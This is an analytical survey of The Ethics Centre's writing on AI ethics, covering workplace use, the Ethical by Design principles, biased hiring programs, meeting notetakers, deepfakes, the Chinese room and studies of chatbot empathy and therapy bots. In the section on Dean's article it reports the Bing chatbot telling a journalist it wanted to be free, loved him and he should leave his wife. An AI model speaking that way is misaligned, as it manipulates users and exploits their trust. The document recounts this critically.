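# The Ethics Centre's articles and explainers on AI ethics

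## The Ethics Centre, its writers and how they reason about AI

The Ethics Centre is a not-for-profit organisation in Sydney that promotes ethical thinking in business, public life and private decisions. In *Being better is possible* (2026), Simon Longstaff says the Centre offers critical-thinking programs for young Australians, live events such as the Festival of Dangerous Ideas, decision-making frameworks for businesses and a free ethics counselling service. Longstaff became the Centre's first Executive Director in 1991 and is still one of its most frequent writers.

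The Centre has published on artificial intelligence since at least 2017, for readers with no technical background. Its writers mostly argue under their own names rather than state an official position for the Centre. Some are staff: Tim Dean, the Resident Philosopher; Daniel Finlay, a philosopher who coordinates its youth work; and Aubrey Blanche, who spent more than 13 years in technology companies before joining in 2025 to run its ethical advisory work. Matthew Beard, another philosopher, wrote the Centre's 2018 technology principles with Longstaff. Others are academics from business schools and research institutes, people from industry, and a few entrants in the Centre's Young Writers' Competition, some still at school.

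The Centre sorts this writing by label. An Explainer sets out a concept or thought experiment and is usually published under the Centre's own name. The 2018 *Ethics Explainer* on the Turing test is typical. It starts with Alan Turing's proposal to call a machine intelligent if a judge, conversing through a screen, mistakes it for a person. It then discusses Duplex, a Google system that had just phoned a hair salon and passed for human on that one subject. Opinion + Analysis is the label for argued articles, but the Centre applies it loosely. It also covers "Ask an ethicist", a column of answers to readers' questions, and event summaries such as *3 things we learnt from The Ethics of AI* (2025), which relay what the speakers said and add little argument. Reports are longer documents for organisations. The main one on AI is Ethical by Design, a set of eight principles that the Centre reissued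 for AI in May 2026.

Some of the articles first appeared elsewhere. Guy Bate and Rhiannon Lloyd, of the University of Auckland, wrote *AI can slowly shift an organisation's core principles* (2026) for The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public. Gwilym David Blunt's *We are turning into subscription slaves* is dated April 2025, but the Festival of Dangerous Ideas ran it in 2023.

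The Centre also sells advice on the subject it writes about. *The question AI can't answer for us* (2026), the article that launched the AI version of Ethical by Design, ends with the consulting service's email address, which also appears on the report's download page. Blanche, the report's named author, also leads the Centre's work with client organisations. These articles often conclude that organisations need to reflect more carefully, and the Centre sells help with this. That commercial interest is relevant to the conclusion, though it doesn't make any of the arguments false. On the other hand, Blanche told the Centre's interviewer on joining that responsible use begins with asking whether to use AI at all. The Centre also published Dia Bianca Lao's competition essay *The ethics of AI's untaxed future* (2025), which criticises job cuts at Commonwealth Bank, one of the organisations Dean's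 biography says he has run workshops for.

Two of the writers disclose using AI in their work. Chatonsky used it to help draft *Will AI be the risk we chose not to see?* (2026), and also discloses that he invests in Australian AI companies. Blanche used it to review research and as a first editor for *Should your AI notetaker be in the room?* (2026). By contrast, the 2024 Young Writers' Competition didn't allow students to use AI at all, according to one entrant.

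### From robots to loss of control

Longstaff (2017), in *The rise of Artificial Intelligence and its impact on our future*, began with robots taking jobs. He compared the anxiety about this to that of the first Industrial Revolution, when people could at least see how the machines worked. He then asked whether a machine with no mortality of its own can comfort a cancer patient, and what a machine will do when truth and compassion conflict and there is no right answer. The Centre's writers have kept returning to both questions. Longstaff (2020), in *Are we ready for the world to come?*, was blunter about work and wrote that mass employment would soon end.

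As well as writing about robots, The Ethics Centre published an article on AI companions in 2018, seven years before its recent run of articles on that subject. In *Making friends with machines*, Oscar Schwartz spent a few weeks with Replika, a chatbot sold as a companion, and reported feeling no attachment to it.

OpenAI's release of ChatGPT at the end of 2022 shifted the articles' examples from machinery to words and images. In February 2024, Longstaff's *AI might pose a risk to humanity, but it could also transform it* discussed the Hollywood actors who had gone on strike the year before, fearing that digital doubles would replace them. Two months later Stella Browne, then in year 12, wrote about AI-written essays. In 2025 and 2026 the articles became more frequent and closer to everyday life, covering therapy chatbots, deepfakes of schoolgirls, AI at work and notetakers in meetings. In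 June 2026 Chatonsky ranked the loss of human control over AI alongside climate change as a civilisation-scale risk.

After that, the Centre published less about AI. In July and August 2026 it published no article mainly about the subject. *5 things we learnt from Festival of Dangerous Ideas 2026* mentions AI in only part of a sentence, which reports the journalist Maria Ressa's warning that AI is crowding out trusted human sources. From September to late November the Centre published one piece on AI, *When money, power and AI collide, can lawyers uphold ethics?* (2026), an abridged speech by the barrister Bret Walker. The Centre's own writers covered other subjects in those months, including a cheating scandal in cricket, a dead racehorse and the medical care of prisoners.

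### Three theories and one workplace question

Most of these authors reason with the same three ethical theories, whether or not they name them. The clearest example is *Ask an ethicist*, a September column in which Finlay (2025) replies to a reader whose workplace is introducing AI tools and who has heard so many mixed messages that they no longer know whether to use them, or how much.

He starts with consequentialism, the view that outcomes decide what is right. The benefits he lists are faster data analysis, help with documents and images on demand. The harms include hallucinations, which are false statements that a chatbot presents as certain, and he adds that a chatbot's human manner makes people trust these statements more than they should. He also considers the indirect effects of electricity use, water use and greenhouse emissions.

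Finlay writes that the growth of AI threatens to more than double "our electricity needs". That can't mean electricity as a whole. The International Energy Agency estimated in *Energy and AI* (2025) that the world's data centres used about 1.5% of global electricity in 2024 and would use a little under 3% by 2030. Data centres' own consumption may well double, which is a real problem for a grid that is phasing out coal, but a much smaller one than Finlay suggests. The reader is also asking about one person's use, and one person's email summaries add almost nothing to the total. Finlay mentions that some consequentialists judge single acts while others judge rules or habits. The choice matters here because the single act looks harmless, while a rule that everyone may use AI for everything could look quite bad. He doesn't say which to apply, and instead asks the reader how they would weigh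 it all up.

Deontology, the second theory, is about rights and duties, and Finlay applies it to creative work. Companies trained their models on the writing, art and music of real people, many of whom never agreed to it, and businesses can now use those models instead of hiring artists. If artists have a right here, saving a business time doesn't override it. Walker argues more purely from duty in his speech. He says a lawyer owes the court candour and the client personal judgement, so AI-generated legal advice is wrong, and "no financial dimension or consequence alleviates that condition". He wants lawyers who mislead a court this way to pay the costs personally.

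Walker's lawyer is the one breaking the duty, though, whereas Finlay's reader hasn't copied anybody's book. Showing that a wrong in making a tool creates a duty for the person using it requires an account of complicity, and Finlay doesn't give one. Ariel Bai, a school student, offers a rough start in *How should we decide between the art and the artist?* (2026), which isn't about AI. Bai asks whether people may go on enjoying the work of disgraced artists, and answers with a sliding scale on which the more actively you support the wrongdoer, the stronger the justification you need. Rereading a book you already own is at one end and buying an expensive concert ticket is at the other. Applied to AI in the office, the scale would distinguish trying a free chatbot from paying for a company-wide subscription, and both from generating advertising pictures that an illustrator would otherwise have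 drawn.

The third theory, virtue ethics, judges acts by the character they express and form. Finlay describes a virtue as a valuable middle ground between extremes. He sees compassion and justice in using AI to speed up drug development, but warns that people who rely on a chatbot to think for them risk becoming "intellectually lazy or incompetent". Here he moves away from the ordinary workplace the reader asked about and takes his examples of virtuous use from laboratories and field research. He never applies all three theories to the same use of AI, so it is hard to see whether they would agree.

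The method does not reach a verdict in this column. Finlay ends by telling the reader to keep up some critical reflection and decide what kind of use "feels right to you and your purpose". This is hard to reconcile with his second theory, because if an artist has a right, it holds however the employee feels about it. He also says only that opting out is "hopefully" still the employee's choice, which offers no guidance to someone whose manager has made the tool compulsory.

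The reticence does have a theory behind it. Longstaff argued in the 2017 article that some ethical dilemmas have, in principle, no right answer, because two conflicting values can carry equal weight. In *Complexity is not beyond us* (2026) he separates morality, which a person can practise out of habit, from ethics, which requires an examined life. On that view, the writer's main task is to get the reader to examine the question. But the existence of unanswerable dilemmas doesn't show that the advertising pictures are one of them. The gain is money, the loss falls on people who never consented, and whoever orders the pictures learns nothing by it. Consequentialists might still disagree about whether the gain outweighs the loss, but two of the three theories support the same conclusion, and Finlay could have said so.

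Blanche does reach a verdict, and I suspect it comes more easily because she asks about only one tool in one setting. She thinks everyone in a meeting should know that a notetaker is recording, understand what happens to the data and feel free to refuse. From those conditions she derives a working rule: no notetaker in sensitive or confidential conversations, a spoken disclosure at the start, and notes by hand if anyone objects.

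### Whether AI weakens thinking or provokes it

Finlay bases his worry about laziness on what he calls an increasing body of research, but he doesn't name any studies. Two guest writers had written about the same worry that winter and reached different conclusions.

Emma Wilkins, a journalist, bases her argument in *We can raise children who think before they prompt* (2025) on values. She says companies and governments took to AI quickly because they prize efficiency and fear falling behind, but a family can prize other things. If it values learning, how a child produces something matters as much as the result, so the child has a reason to brainstorm unaided. Wilkins herself wants to "arrive at understanding and insight, not generate it", even when that is slow. She doesn't expect her children to keep all of her values, but she hopes they will keep consulting their own.

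She also expects honesty to steer children away from cheating. In *On plagiarism, fairness and AI* (2024), Browne asks why it should be wrong to use AI for one's work. The usual argument is that AI unfairly lets people match others' results without the same effort. Browne replies that talent does this too, and nobody marks a gifted student down for finishing in an hour. The reply is clever, but I don't think it works, because a mark is supposed to measure what the student can do, and talent belongs to the student in a way that ChatGPT doesn't. Browne draws on Kierkegaard to argue that a piece of writing has worth because a person meant something by it, which is close to Wilkins's view.

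Lucy Gill-Simmen, who teaches marketing at Royal Holloway, University of London, is more hopeful. In *Where did the wonder go – and can AI help us find it?* (2025), she grants that instant answers may dull curiosity and that ChatGPT can encourage shortcuts. But her students ask it for a poem about climate change in the voice of Virginia Woolf, then work out which parts of the imitation succeed and which fail. She says AI used this way is a dialogue partner that makes students question their assumptions. She calls the research mixed and says much depends on how people use the tool.

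Wilkins and Gill-Simmen agree about shortcuts but disagree about which part of the work teaches the student. Wilkins thinks students learn by producing the work. Gill-Simmen thinks they can learn by judging something a machine produced, although a student has to have read some Woolf before that judgment is worth much.

In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues report an experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey who were practising mathematics. Some students had no AI, some had an ordinary GPT-4 chat window, and others had a tutoring version that gave hints prepared with teachers and withheld the answers. During practice, the chat group scored 48% better than the students without AI, and the tutoring group scored 127% better. When all the students then sat an exam without AI, the chat group scored 17% worse than those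 who had practised without it, and the tutoring group scored about the same as them.

Wilkins is right, at least in this subject, about what happens when students use a chatbot however they like. Gill-Simmen is also right that design matters, since the hints removed nearly all of the harm. But she hoped for much more than the absence of harm, and students who used the better design improved in practice but did no better on the exam than those who used pencil and paper. The result is also awkward for Wilkins in one respect, because the students were protected by a restriction that adults had built into the software, whereas she relies on values that a child holds and applies alone.

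The experiment used a 2023 model and exercises with right answers, and it didn't try to measure curiosity. A fair test of the Woolf lesson would have to check how well the students read and write without AI some weeks later, and compare them with a class that had spent the same hours on Woolf's own writing.

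## Eight principles for building and using AI

Longstaff argued in 2019 that technical mastery without ethical restraint is tyranny. *Ethical by Design* (2018), which he wrote with Beard, had already given a reason for this view. It describes "techno-logic", the habit of treating everything as something to measure, store and control. This habit has helped raise living standards for millions of people, but when applied to people, it gives whoever has the tools a licence to steer everyone else. The paper's example is a 2014 study in which researchers changed what Facebook users saw in their feeds and found that this shifted the users' moods. The researchers did not screen the users for mental health problems or debrief them afterwards.

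As a restraint, they propose eight principles for any technology, including wheelbarrows and weapons. "Ought before can" is numbered zero because it governs the rest. That is probably why the Centre's *Thought Leadership* page still advertises "seven guiding principles".

| Principle | What it asks of a designer | Example in the 2018 report |
|---|---|---|
| Ought before can | Ask why anyone should build the thing before asking whether it is possible | The scientists in *Jurassic Park* |
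| Non-instrumentalism | Never treat people, or anything else valuable in itself, as part of the machine | reCaptcha, a test to tell humans from software, whose users were training AI, mostly without knowing it |
| Self-determination | Protect the freedom of everyone affected, including people who don't use the product | Pokémon Go, a phone game that drew crowds to places whose owners hadn't agreed to take part |
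| Responsibility | Anticipate every way people might use the product, and design for it | Killer robots |
| Net benefit | Do more good than harm, and still reduce the harm | An altered mousepox virus, made for pest control, that killed every mouse in the laboratory test |
| Fairness | Treat like cases alike and different cases differently | Compas, a program some US states use to predict reoffending |
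| Accessibility | Include the most vulnerable user | An artificial heart that fits 86% of men and 20% of women |
| Purpose | Solve a real problem and be honest about the product's limits | Swimwear labelled as unsuitable for water |

In *A framework for ethical AI* (2023), The Ethics Centre recommended the same eight principles to AI developers, governments writing regulation and the public judging whether a system is good enough. It reasoned that developers who want to profit from AI's benefits must also accept responsibility for its harms. That is fair, but profit can't be the only basis for that responsibility, because a team that gives its model away can do just as much damage.

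### A hiring program that learns from biased records

Suppose a company trains a program on ten years of its hiring decisions and uses it to rank new applicants. The company's managers favoured men for most of those years. The program has no field for sex, but it ranks applicants with career gaps lower because successful applicants rarely had them.

The principle of "ought before can" requires the company to say why it wants the program at all. Beard and Longstaff remark that an efficient serial killer is no improvement on a bumbling one. They count efficiency as good only when it serves something else, so speed alone is not a sufficient reason.

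The program fails most clearly on fairness. Beard and Longstaff tell designers to look beyond correlation for real differences between people, and here the career gap predicts only what biased managers used to do. They would have an independent auditor examine the method and the data. They would also test the results for skew, even if nobody meant to discriminate, and give rejected applicants an impartial appeal. For Compas, they suggest finding out which data correlate strongly with race and checking whether the program still works without them. The hiring company could do the same with career gaps and sex.

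The principle of responsibility requires a record of where the data came from, which would have shown a buyer whose judgments the program was copying. A vendor who sells the program as objective breaks the principle of purpose. Under the principle of self-determination, the applicants count as non-users because the company is the customer. They have had no say in whether a machine reads their applications.

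Accessibility protects applicants who have a gap in their work history because of illness, or who can't manage the online form. *People first* (Parker, 2023) describes how staff at Service NSW government centres greet visitors and, if they need it, walk them through the online process. A recruiter could offer the same help, but someone would have to make sure the program didn't mark those applicants down later.

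The Centre's other early treatment of bias is by a guest, the head of an Australian software company. Waddell (2019), in *Injecting artificial intelligence with human empathy*, reports that Compas was twice as likely to misclassify non-white defendants as higher risk, and asks what would happen if recruiters in Australia screened applicants with something similar. He calls this a training issue and says that AI trained mostly on Caucasian faces will disadvantage minorities. That is a reasonable explanation of errors in facial recognition, but Compas uses a defendant's criminal history and answers to a questionnaire, not faces. More varied data wouldn't necessarily help the hiring company either. If its managers rejected good women for ten years, adding another ten years of their decisions would still train the program to reject good women.

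Beard and Longstaff point out that Compas was fair by one measure and unfair by another. Its predictions were right about 60% of the time for both black and white defendants, but its mistakes tended to overestimate the risk of black defendants and underestimate that of white ones.

The same thing can happen in hiring. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 60 of the men and 30 of the women would do it well. The program recommends 60 men, of whom 48 are good, and 20 women, of whom 16 are good. The employer can trust its recommendations of men and women equally, since four in five turn out well. But the program has turned away 20% of the good men (12 of 60) and 47% of the good women (14 of 30).

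Tuning the program can close that gap, but it opens another. As long as the two groups differ in this way and the program makes mistakes, it can't be equally reliable for both groups and also make each kind of mistake equally often in both. Beard and Longstaff say, a little loosely, that equal accuracy and equal severity of error are mathematically incompatible. They don't say which the designer should choose. The principle "treat like cases alike" can't settle the choice, because each measure treats like cases alike in its own way. The company in the example has a harder problem, because its records show only whom the managers liked, not how many of the women would have done the job well.

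Two of the principles, fairness and self-determination, also conflict. To find out whether the program rejects good applicants more often if they are women or disabled, an auditor has to know which applicants are women or disabled. Fairness is a reason for the company to collect that information, but self-determination is a reason to let applicants withhold it. The people with the most to fear from disclosure are the most likely to withhold it, and if enough of them do, the audit is worthless.

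Beard and Longstaff give two rules for conflicts. The first is that a designer may never sacrifice something valuable in itself for something merely useful, so neither fairness nor freedom can be sacrificed to save recruiters time. But that rule doesn't rank fairness against freedom. The second is that nobody should build a technology that fails any of the eight principles, however much good it would do. That rule resolves the conflict by cancelling the program, which returns hiring to the managers whose bias caused the problem.

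They see the difficulty when they discuss Compas. They ask whether a less unfair system is acceptable when the human one is demonstrably unfair, and leave designers to answer. A sensible answer would be yes, provided an audit confirms the improvement and a rejected applicant can appeal to a person, but their all-or-nothing rule excludes that answer. Beard (2019), in *The new rules of ethical design in tech*, is less strict. He assumes that designers will make trade-offs, such as between privacy and customisation, and asks them to defend these in public. This helps, but it doesn't prevent designers from defending bad trade-offs.

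### What changed in 2026

The Ethics Centre aimed the 2018 version of the report at people editing genomes, building driverless cars or writing social media algorithms. The new version, *Ethical By Design* (2026), covers only AI, and is also for organisations deciding whether to use AI that somebody else has built. Blanche keeps the core principles and pairs each with practical actions. The Ethics Centre says in its launch article that only the application is new, and names three issues that AI has made pressing: the environmental impact of training and running models, the hidden labour behind them, and synthetic content.

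Blanche discusses the first two at more length in *Beyond Silicon Valley*, an undated conference talk published by Conffab. She says AI companies use contractors to find data labellers, often in precarious places such as Kenya and Venezuela. Workers take tasks from a queue, and those who miss some fall behind in the line for better-paid ones, so people stay at their computers at all hours while the rates drop. Many see disturbing material, get no mental health support and have signed agreements not to talk about it. Blanche stresses that somebody chose each of these arrangements. A company buying a custom model can ask its supplier about workers' pay and breaks.

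The 2018 principles easily cover this. Their mildest example of a breach of non-instrumentalism was a web user who unknowingly trained an AI by typing out a blurry word. A person who labels violent images all night for a falling wage is a far worse example, but the 2018 paper overlooked workers because it focused on customers.

To limit environmental harm, Blanche recommends smaller, carefully chosen datasets, arguing that training a model often uses more water and carbon than running it. That depends on how many people use the model. Training happens once, but each answer uses a little more water and carbon, and for a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users the total exceeds what training used. Her advice still holds, since smaller models also use less of both when they run.

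### Consent to a notetaker

Blanche's article on AI notetakers shows how much work it takes to put self-determination into practice. Her conditions are knowledge, understanding and freedom to refuse. Before she can explain to anyone what happens to the data, she has to find out which company's model the tool runs on, whether it trains on users' conversations (most do unless someone changes the setting), where it stores the recordings and which security certificates the provider holds. She then includes the main points in her spoken disclosure.

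The person who brings the tool has to do this because the tool may not. Early notetakers appeared in the list of attendees, but some newer ones give the other attendees no sign that they are there. Blanche therefore wants consent to be explicit and recording to be off by default. In her talk she is scathing about the usual alternative, terms and conditions that people accept once and nobody has time to read. She says such consent may be legal but isn't ethical.

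Freedom to refuse is the hardest condition to meet. Blanche's disclosure assures everyone that they can opt out, but to refuse, a junior employee who hears it from a manager has to object in front of colleagues and make the manager take notes by hand. Most will say it's fine. Asking them privately before the meeting would be a better test of whether they mean it, and Blanche's reasoning supports doing this.

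### Deepfakes and the person in the picture

The Centre's writers have discussed deepfakes more closely than any other synthetic content. In *That's not me* (2025), Finlay begins with a Melbourne high school where fake, sexually explicit images of 60 girls circulated early that year. He mentions fraud, political manipulation and pornography made without consent, but notes that all of these existed before deepfakes. He argues that deepfakes add an injury to autonomy, which he defines as the ability to think and act authentically and in one's own best interests.

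He compares the victim of a deepfake to a girl who begins to wonder whether she is attracted to women, in a family and community that disapprove. She may be formally free to choose, but other people have shaped her mind so thoroughly that she can hardly govern herself. He says deepfakes do this more directly. A convincing video of something you never did makes you doubt your own memory and takes away your control over who other people think you are. If he is right, the victim has suffered a wrong even if she loses no money and nobody touches her. That would answer the almost one in ten young people who, he reports, think deepfakes are harmless because they aren't real.

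The conclusion is right, but the argument combines two different harms: self-doubt and losing control over how others see you. Few of the 60 girls can have doubted their own memories. They knew the images were false, but that didn't help, because their classmates had seen them. A girl loses control over how others see her even if she never finds out about the images, and self-doubt can't explain why that case is wrong. Non-instrumentalism explains it better, because whoever made the images used a real person as raw material.

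Beard had argued earlier that deepfakes have to be treated at the cause. Finlay thinks the cause is a lack of education in consent and respectful relationships, and says that only the ability to put yourself in someone else's position can end this kind of abuse. But a boy who spreads such pictures may know exactly how humiliating they are and spread them for that reason.

The advocate Grace Tame, whom Finlay cites, wants to outlaw the tools that make deepfake pornography. The 2018 framework is more useful here than Finlay's appeal to empathy. Beard and Longstaff accept that toolmakers aren't to blame for every misuse, since people also kill with hammers. But they excuse a maker only if the tool's benefits outweigh its foreseeable harms and the maker has taken all reasonable steps to prevent those harms. A general image editor that blocks sexual images of real people could meet both conditions,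 but an app built to undress people in photographs can't meet either. A ban on such an app wouldn't have to wait for teenagers to learn empathy.

### Values that drift and principles without enforcement

Bate and Lloyd dispute an assumption behind all of this, that an organisation's values stay fixed while it checks its technology against them. They say generative AI automates plausible language, and so produces the texts in which organisations explain themselves. A manager who wants to avoid a hard conversation has a chatbot draft an employee's performance feedback. The tone is smoother, but it is harder to find the judgment in it or tell who made it. A sole trader answers customers with AI, and good service soon comes to mean an instant reply rather than a considered one. Nobody has broken a rule, and each step felt helpful. Bate and Lloyd call this value drift and compare it with social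 media, which they say gradually changed what people expected of privacy.

They conclude that organisations can't write their values down once, turn them into checklists and enforce them forever. They would keep principles, but also have organisations regularly review the decisions AI has helped to make in areas such as hiring and performance management, watch for changes in what fairness or care means, and make clear who is responsible for the reasoning behind each decision.

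The criticism about checklists applies only weakly to the Centre. Beard and Longstaff refused to write detailed rules for fear of creating "a culture of compliance", and in 2026 the Centre again says its framework isn't a checklist. The claim about fixed values applies more strongly, because the Centre also says its ethical foundations "haven't shifted" since 2018. The people who apply the principles can come to mean something else by "fair" even if the wording stays the same.

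But the remedy fails if everyone's idea of good feedback drifts together, because the reviewers' idea drifts too and they will find nothing wrong. They need something unchanged to compare against, such as feedback letters from before the chatbot arrived or a written statement of what the organisation used to mean by care. The objection is therefore a reason to keep old principles, in enough detail that a later reader can tell what has changed. Bate and Lloyd also illustrate drift without measuring it, and comparing the old letters with new ones would be a simple way to start.

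Brent Mittelstadt's *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019) raises a different problem, that a company can understand a principle and still ignore it. He compares AI development with medicine. Doctors share the aim of promoting their patients' health and owe duties to them. They have long-standing professional norms, tested ways of putting principles into practice, and regulators and courts that can punish them. He argues that AI developers lack all of these.

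Beard and Longstaff had already conceded part of this. Their framework "isn't a silver bullet", they write, since medicine has clear guidelines and malpractice still happens. They propose education that forms character, and illustrate it with a story from the Vietnam War. An officer found a young marine pointing his rifle at a Vietnamese woman's head and said only "Marines don't do that", and the marine lowered the rifle. But the story supports Mittelstadt's argument. The officer's sentence worked because the marine belonged to an old institution with a settled idea of what its members do, and there is no equivalent sentence about software developers.

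The Centre's writers have done better on method. Beard's 2019 article recommends an ethical pre-mortem, in which a team imagines before launch that its product has become a moral disaster and works backwards to the causes. It also recommends a red team, a group that tries to prove the finished product is unethical. The practical actions in Blanche's 2026 report serve the same purpose. In her talk, she adds that a company should decide in advance at what point it will shut its product down, because once the product is earning money, the pressure to keep it running will overwhelm anybody's good intentions.

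A company that sets its own threshold can also move it, so accountability has to come from outside. Beard and Longstaff proposed that designers submit evidence to an independent third party, which would check it before the product could carry a mark and go on sale. In its media release, *Introducing Ethical by Design* (2026), the Centre says that the new report will underpin its advisory work, but an adviser paid by the client isn't an independent third party. Blanche told the Centre's interviewer in 2025 that businesses should refuse to buy from vendors who can't show what they have invested in safety. That would put pressure on vendors if enough buyers did it. Beard is the clearest about the limits of these measures. He distrusts companies that take up ethics in the hope of avoiding regulation, and says that the least powerful person in the room also needs law to rely on.

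The Australian Government's *Australia's AI Ethics Principles* (2019) are also voluntary, and there are also eight of them. Like the Centre's, they cover fairness and human welfare, but they have separate principles for privacy and the right to contest a decision, which the Centre includes under self-determination and fairness. They have no close equivalent to "ought before can", since they guide organisations that have already decided to use AI. In October 2025 the government published simpler guidance that builds on these principles and a later set of ten voluntary guardrails. It sets out six practices, such as deciding who is accountable and testing and monitoring systems. The guidance moves from values towards procedure, as Mittelstadt would want, but it doesn't add a penalty. A woman rejected by the hiring program would still have to complain under Australia's discrimination laws, and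 she would first have to find out that a program had ranked her.

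## Whether chatbots understand or care, and the case against relying on them

Several of the Centre's writers warn people against turning to chatbots for advice, comfort or love. Most of what they say fits the argument that a chatbot imitates understanding but has no inner experience, so it feels nothing for the person talking to it, its care isn't real, and relying on that care is risky. No single article makes the whole argument, and some of the writers' best points don't depend on all of it.

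### The Chinese room

*Thought experiment* (2023), an Explainer published a little over three months after the release of ChatGPT, covers the claim about imitation most fully. It retells a story devised in 1980 by the American philosopher John Searle. A person who reads only English sits in a closed room with a rulebook in English and drawers full of cards with Chinese characters on them. Somebody outside slips a string of characters under the door. The person looks it up in the rulebook, follows the instructions and slides another string back out. A Chinese speaker outside sees a question and a sensible answer, but the person in the room understands neither.

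Searle was attacking "strong AI", the view that a computer has real mental states if it responds exactly as a human would. A related view, functionalism, defines a mental state by what it does, regardless of what produces it or how it feels. If the person in the room can respond as a Chinese speaker would without understanding Chinese, then responding that way isn't enough for understanding.

The Ethics Centre says ChatGPT is a real version of this room. The drawers correspond to the text the model learned from, and the rulebook corresponds to the probabilities it uses to pick the next word. If the person in the room doesn't understand Chinese, and a language model works in much the same way, then the model doesn't understand language either. The Centre adds that if ethical action requires intentions, beliefs or virtues such as honesty, a model without them can follow ethical rules but can't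 be genuinely ethical.

The Explainer calls the thought experiment "much-debated" but leaves out the best-known objection to it, the systems reply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes this reply. The person is only one part of the system, like the processor in a computer, and the rest includes the rulebook, the cards and the notes made along the way. Perhaps the whole system understands Chinese although the person doesn't, just as a Chinese speaker understands Chinese although no single neuron in their brain does.

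Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook, do all the work in his head and walk out of the room. He would then be the whole system and still not know the Chinese word for hamburger. The philosophers David Cole and Ned Block replied that this would be more like two people sharing one head. Cole pointed out that if someone asked in Chinese what the speaker had for breakfast, the answer would express the memories and opinions of a different character, supplied by the program, rather than describe Searle's breakfast. Searle's own ignorance therefore wouldn't settle whether that character understood.

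Philosophers still disagree about whether Searle or the systems reply is right. The Explainer's conclusion depends on Searle being right, because ChatGPT corresponds to the whole room and the story only shows that the person inside doesn't understand Chinese. The drawers also make the systems reply look less plausible than it is. A language model runs each input through billions of numbers adjusted in training, rather than looking up stored sentences, and it can answer questions nobody has asked before. Searle could say that a patient enough person might do that arithmetic by hand without learning any Chinese, but it is less obvious that nothing in such a system understands.

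Even if Searle is right about understanding, the claim about experience needs a separate argument, because a program might understand language without feeling anything, and a robot might be as aware as a dog without understanding any words. Searle later restated his conclusion in terms of consciousness, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that his 1980 argument doesn't directly support that version.

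### Whether a machine can console a patient

In 2017 Longstaff also asked about care, using the example of comforting a cancer patient. He predicted we would discount a machine's support because we would know it had no sense of its own mortality or ours. In *AI and rediscovering our humanity* (2025), he argues that a doctor's consoling touch has a special meaning because the doctor knows what it is to be mortal. He says a machine can only simulate this knowledge, because machines are digital, humans are "wholly analogue", and a digital copy of something analogue is never complete.

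The part about digital copies doesn't help his argument. A healthy thirty-year-old doctor doesn't fully grasp what it is like to be dying at seventy either, but can still console. The relevant difference is that the doctor will die one day and has probably grieved for somebody.

Psychologists can test his prediction, however. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies in which 6,282 people described emotional situations of their own and received replies written by AI. The researchers told some participants that a human had written the reply and others that an AI had. People who believed the writer was human found the reply more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading it. If they suspected the human had used AI to help, their ratings dropped. These effects were largest for replies that stressed shared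 feeling and care, as Longstaff would expect.

People discount support from a machine, but they may still prefer its replies. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026), participants imagined a painful event, such as a father's death, then chose to hear from a human or an AI, both truthfully labelled. In the first study they chose the human 57% of the time, but they rated the AI's replies higher when they chose it. In the second study, where undergraduate assistants wrote the human replies, the AI's ratings were higher by 0.83 points on a seven-point scale. The difference was only 0.18 points in the third, where the human replies came from trained crisis responders and from other people whose answers had scored well for empathy. Participants rated only the replies they had chosen to read, so the AI's scores come from times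 when they were willing to hear from it.

The experiments used short written messages from strangers, so they didn't test care for someone waiting for a biopsy result, or comfort such as holding a person's hand. Longstaff also argues that care means something because another human has chosen to give it, and ratings can't refute that. When a nurse stays after her shift, the patient knows she has given up her evening. In the same experiments, people thought the AI had put more effort into its replies than the humans had, so people can feel grateful to an AI for a sacrifice it didn't make.

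### Dean on trusting a machine

In 2023 a chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine told the journalist Kevin Roose that it wanted to be free and alive, that it loved him, and that he should leave his wife. Roose knew he was talking to software but was still deeply unsettled. Dean's *Machine without a ghost* (2026) uses this exchange to explain anthropomorphism, the habit of attributing human thoughts and feelings to things that aren't human. Nobody can observe another person's mind, so people infer it from speech and behaviour and fill in what is missing. They do the same with a chatbot because it talks like a person.

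Dean mainly worries that people who think a chatbot has a mind may also think it has a conscience and trust it more than they should, while the company behind it may be trying to keep them talking by any means. He wants users to keep reminding themselves that they are dealing with a product.

He says AI researchers are confident that today's language models have no experiences, and that wondering what it is like to be one is as meaningless as wondering what it is like to be an algebraic equation. That is too strong. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), by Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues, checked AI systems for features that leading scientific theories associate with consciousness. It found no strong candidate among the systems of the time, but also no obvious technical barrier to building one. Its working assumption was that the right computations are enough for consciousness,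 which Searle denied. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, began a research programme on the welfare of its models in 2025 and said there was no scientific consensus on whether current or future systems could be conscious.

Dean could reasonably have answered that current models probably don't have feelings, but he didn't. He also concedes that AI might have feelings one day, and if it will make sense to ask about them then, it makes sense to ask now.

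His advice doesn't depend on the answer. A model trained on human writing will produce sentences about longing for freedom whether or not it longs for anything, so those sentences are poor evidence either way. Real feelings wouldn't make it trustworthy either, since con artists also have feelings. For example, the Bing chatbot's advice to Roose about his marriage would have been no better if it had loved him.

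That suggests sorting the arguments against relying on chatbots by whether the danger would remain if the chatbot did feel something. Longstaff's objection would be much weaker. The warning about companies that profit from keeping people talking would still fully apply, and might even become more serious, because the company would be exploiting the chatbot as well as the user.

### Therapy bots

Nearly all the arguments in *Does your therapy bot really care about you?* (2025), by Kristina Novakovic, an ethicist at the research institute RAND Australia, would hold even if the bot did care. She grants that chatbots are cheap and available at any hour in a country where therapy is expensive and psychologists are scarce. *Evaluating Use of Large Language Models for Therapy*, by Agnew and Ong, cites a June 2025 survey of 2,000 American adults in which 24% of users had turned to a language model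 for mental health.

Novakovic objects first that a chatbot has no duty to its user. She says a psychologist answers to a professional board and has a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to act in the patient's best interests. A chatbot company can build a psychological profile from what users confide and use it to target advertising, or sell the information to insurers. She overstates the law, at least in Australia, where the High Court declined in *Breen v Williams* (1996) to impose a general fiduciary duty on doctors. Psychologists still owe their patients care and confidentiality, and the board can discipline them.

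She also argues that patients can't question advice when nobody can see how the model produced it. That is true of large language models but not of Woebot, one of her two examples, which worked mostly from scripts that its makers wrote and could inspect. Her other example, Character.AI, is a site for conversations with invented characters. Its lack of professional duties is a more serious problem because users may not think of it as treatment.

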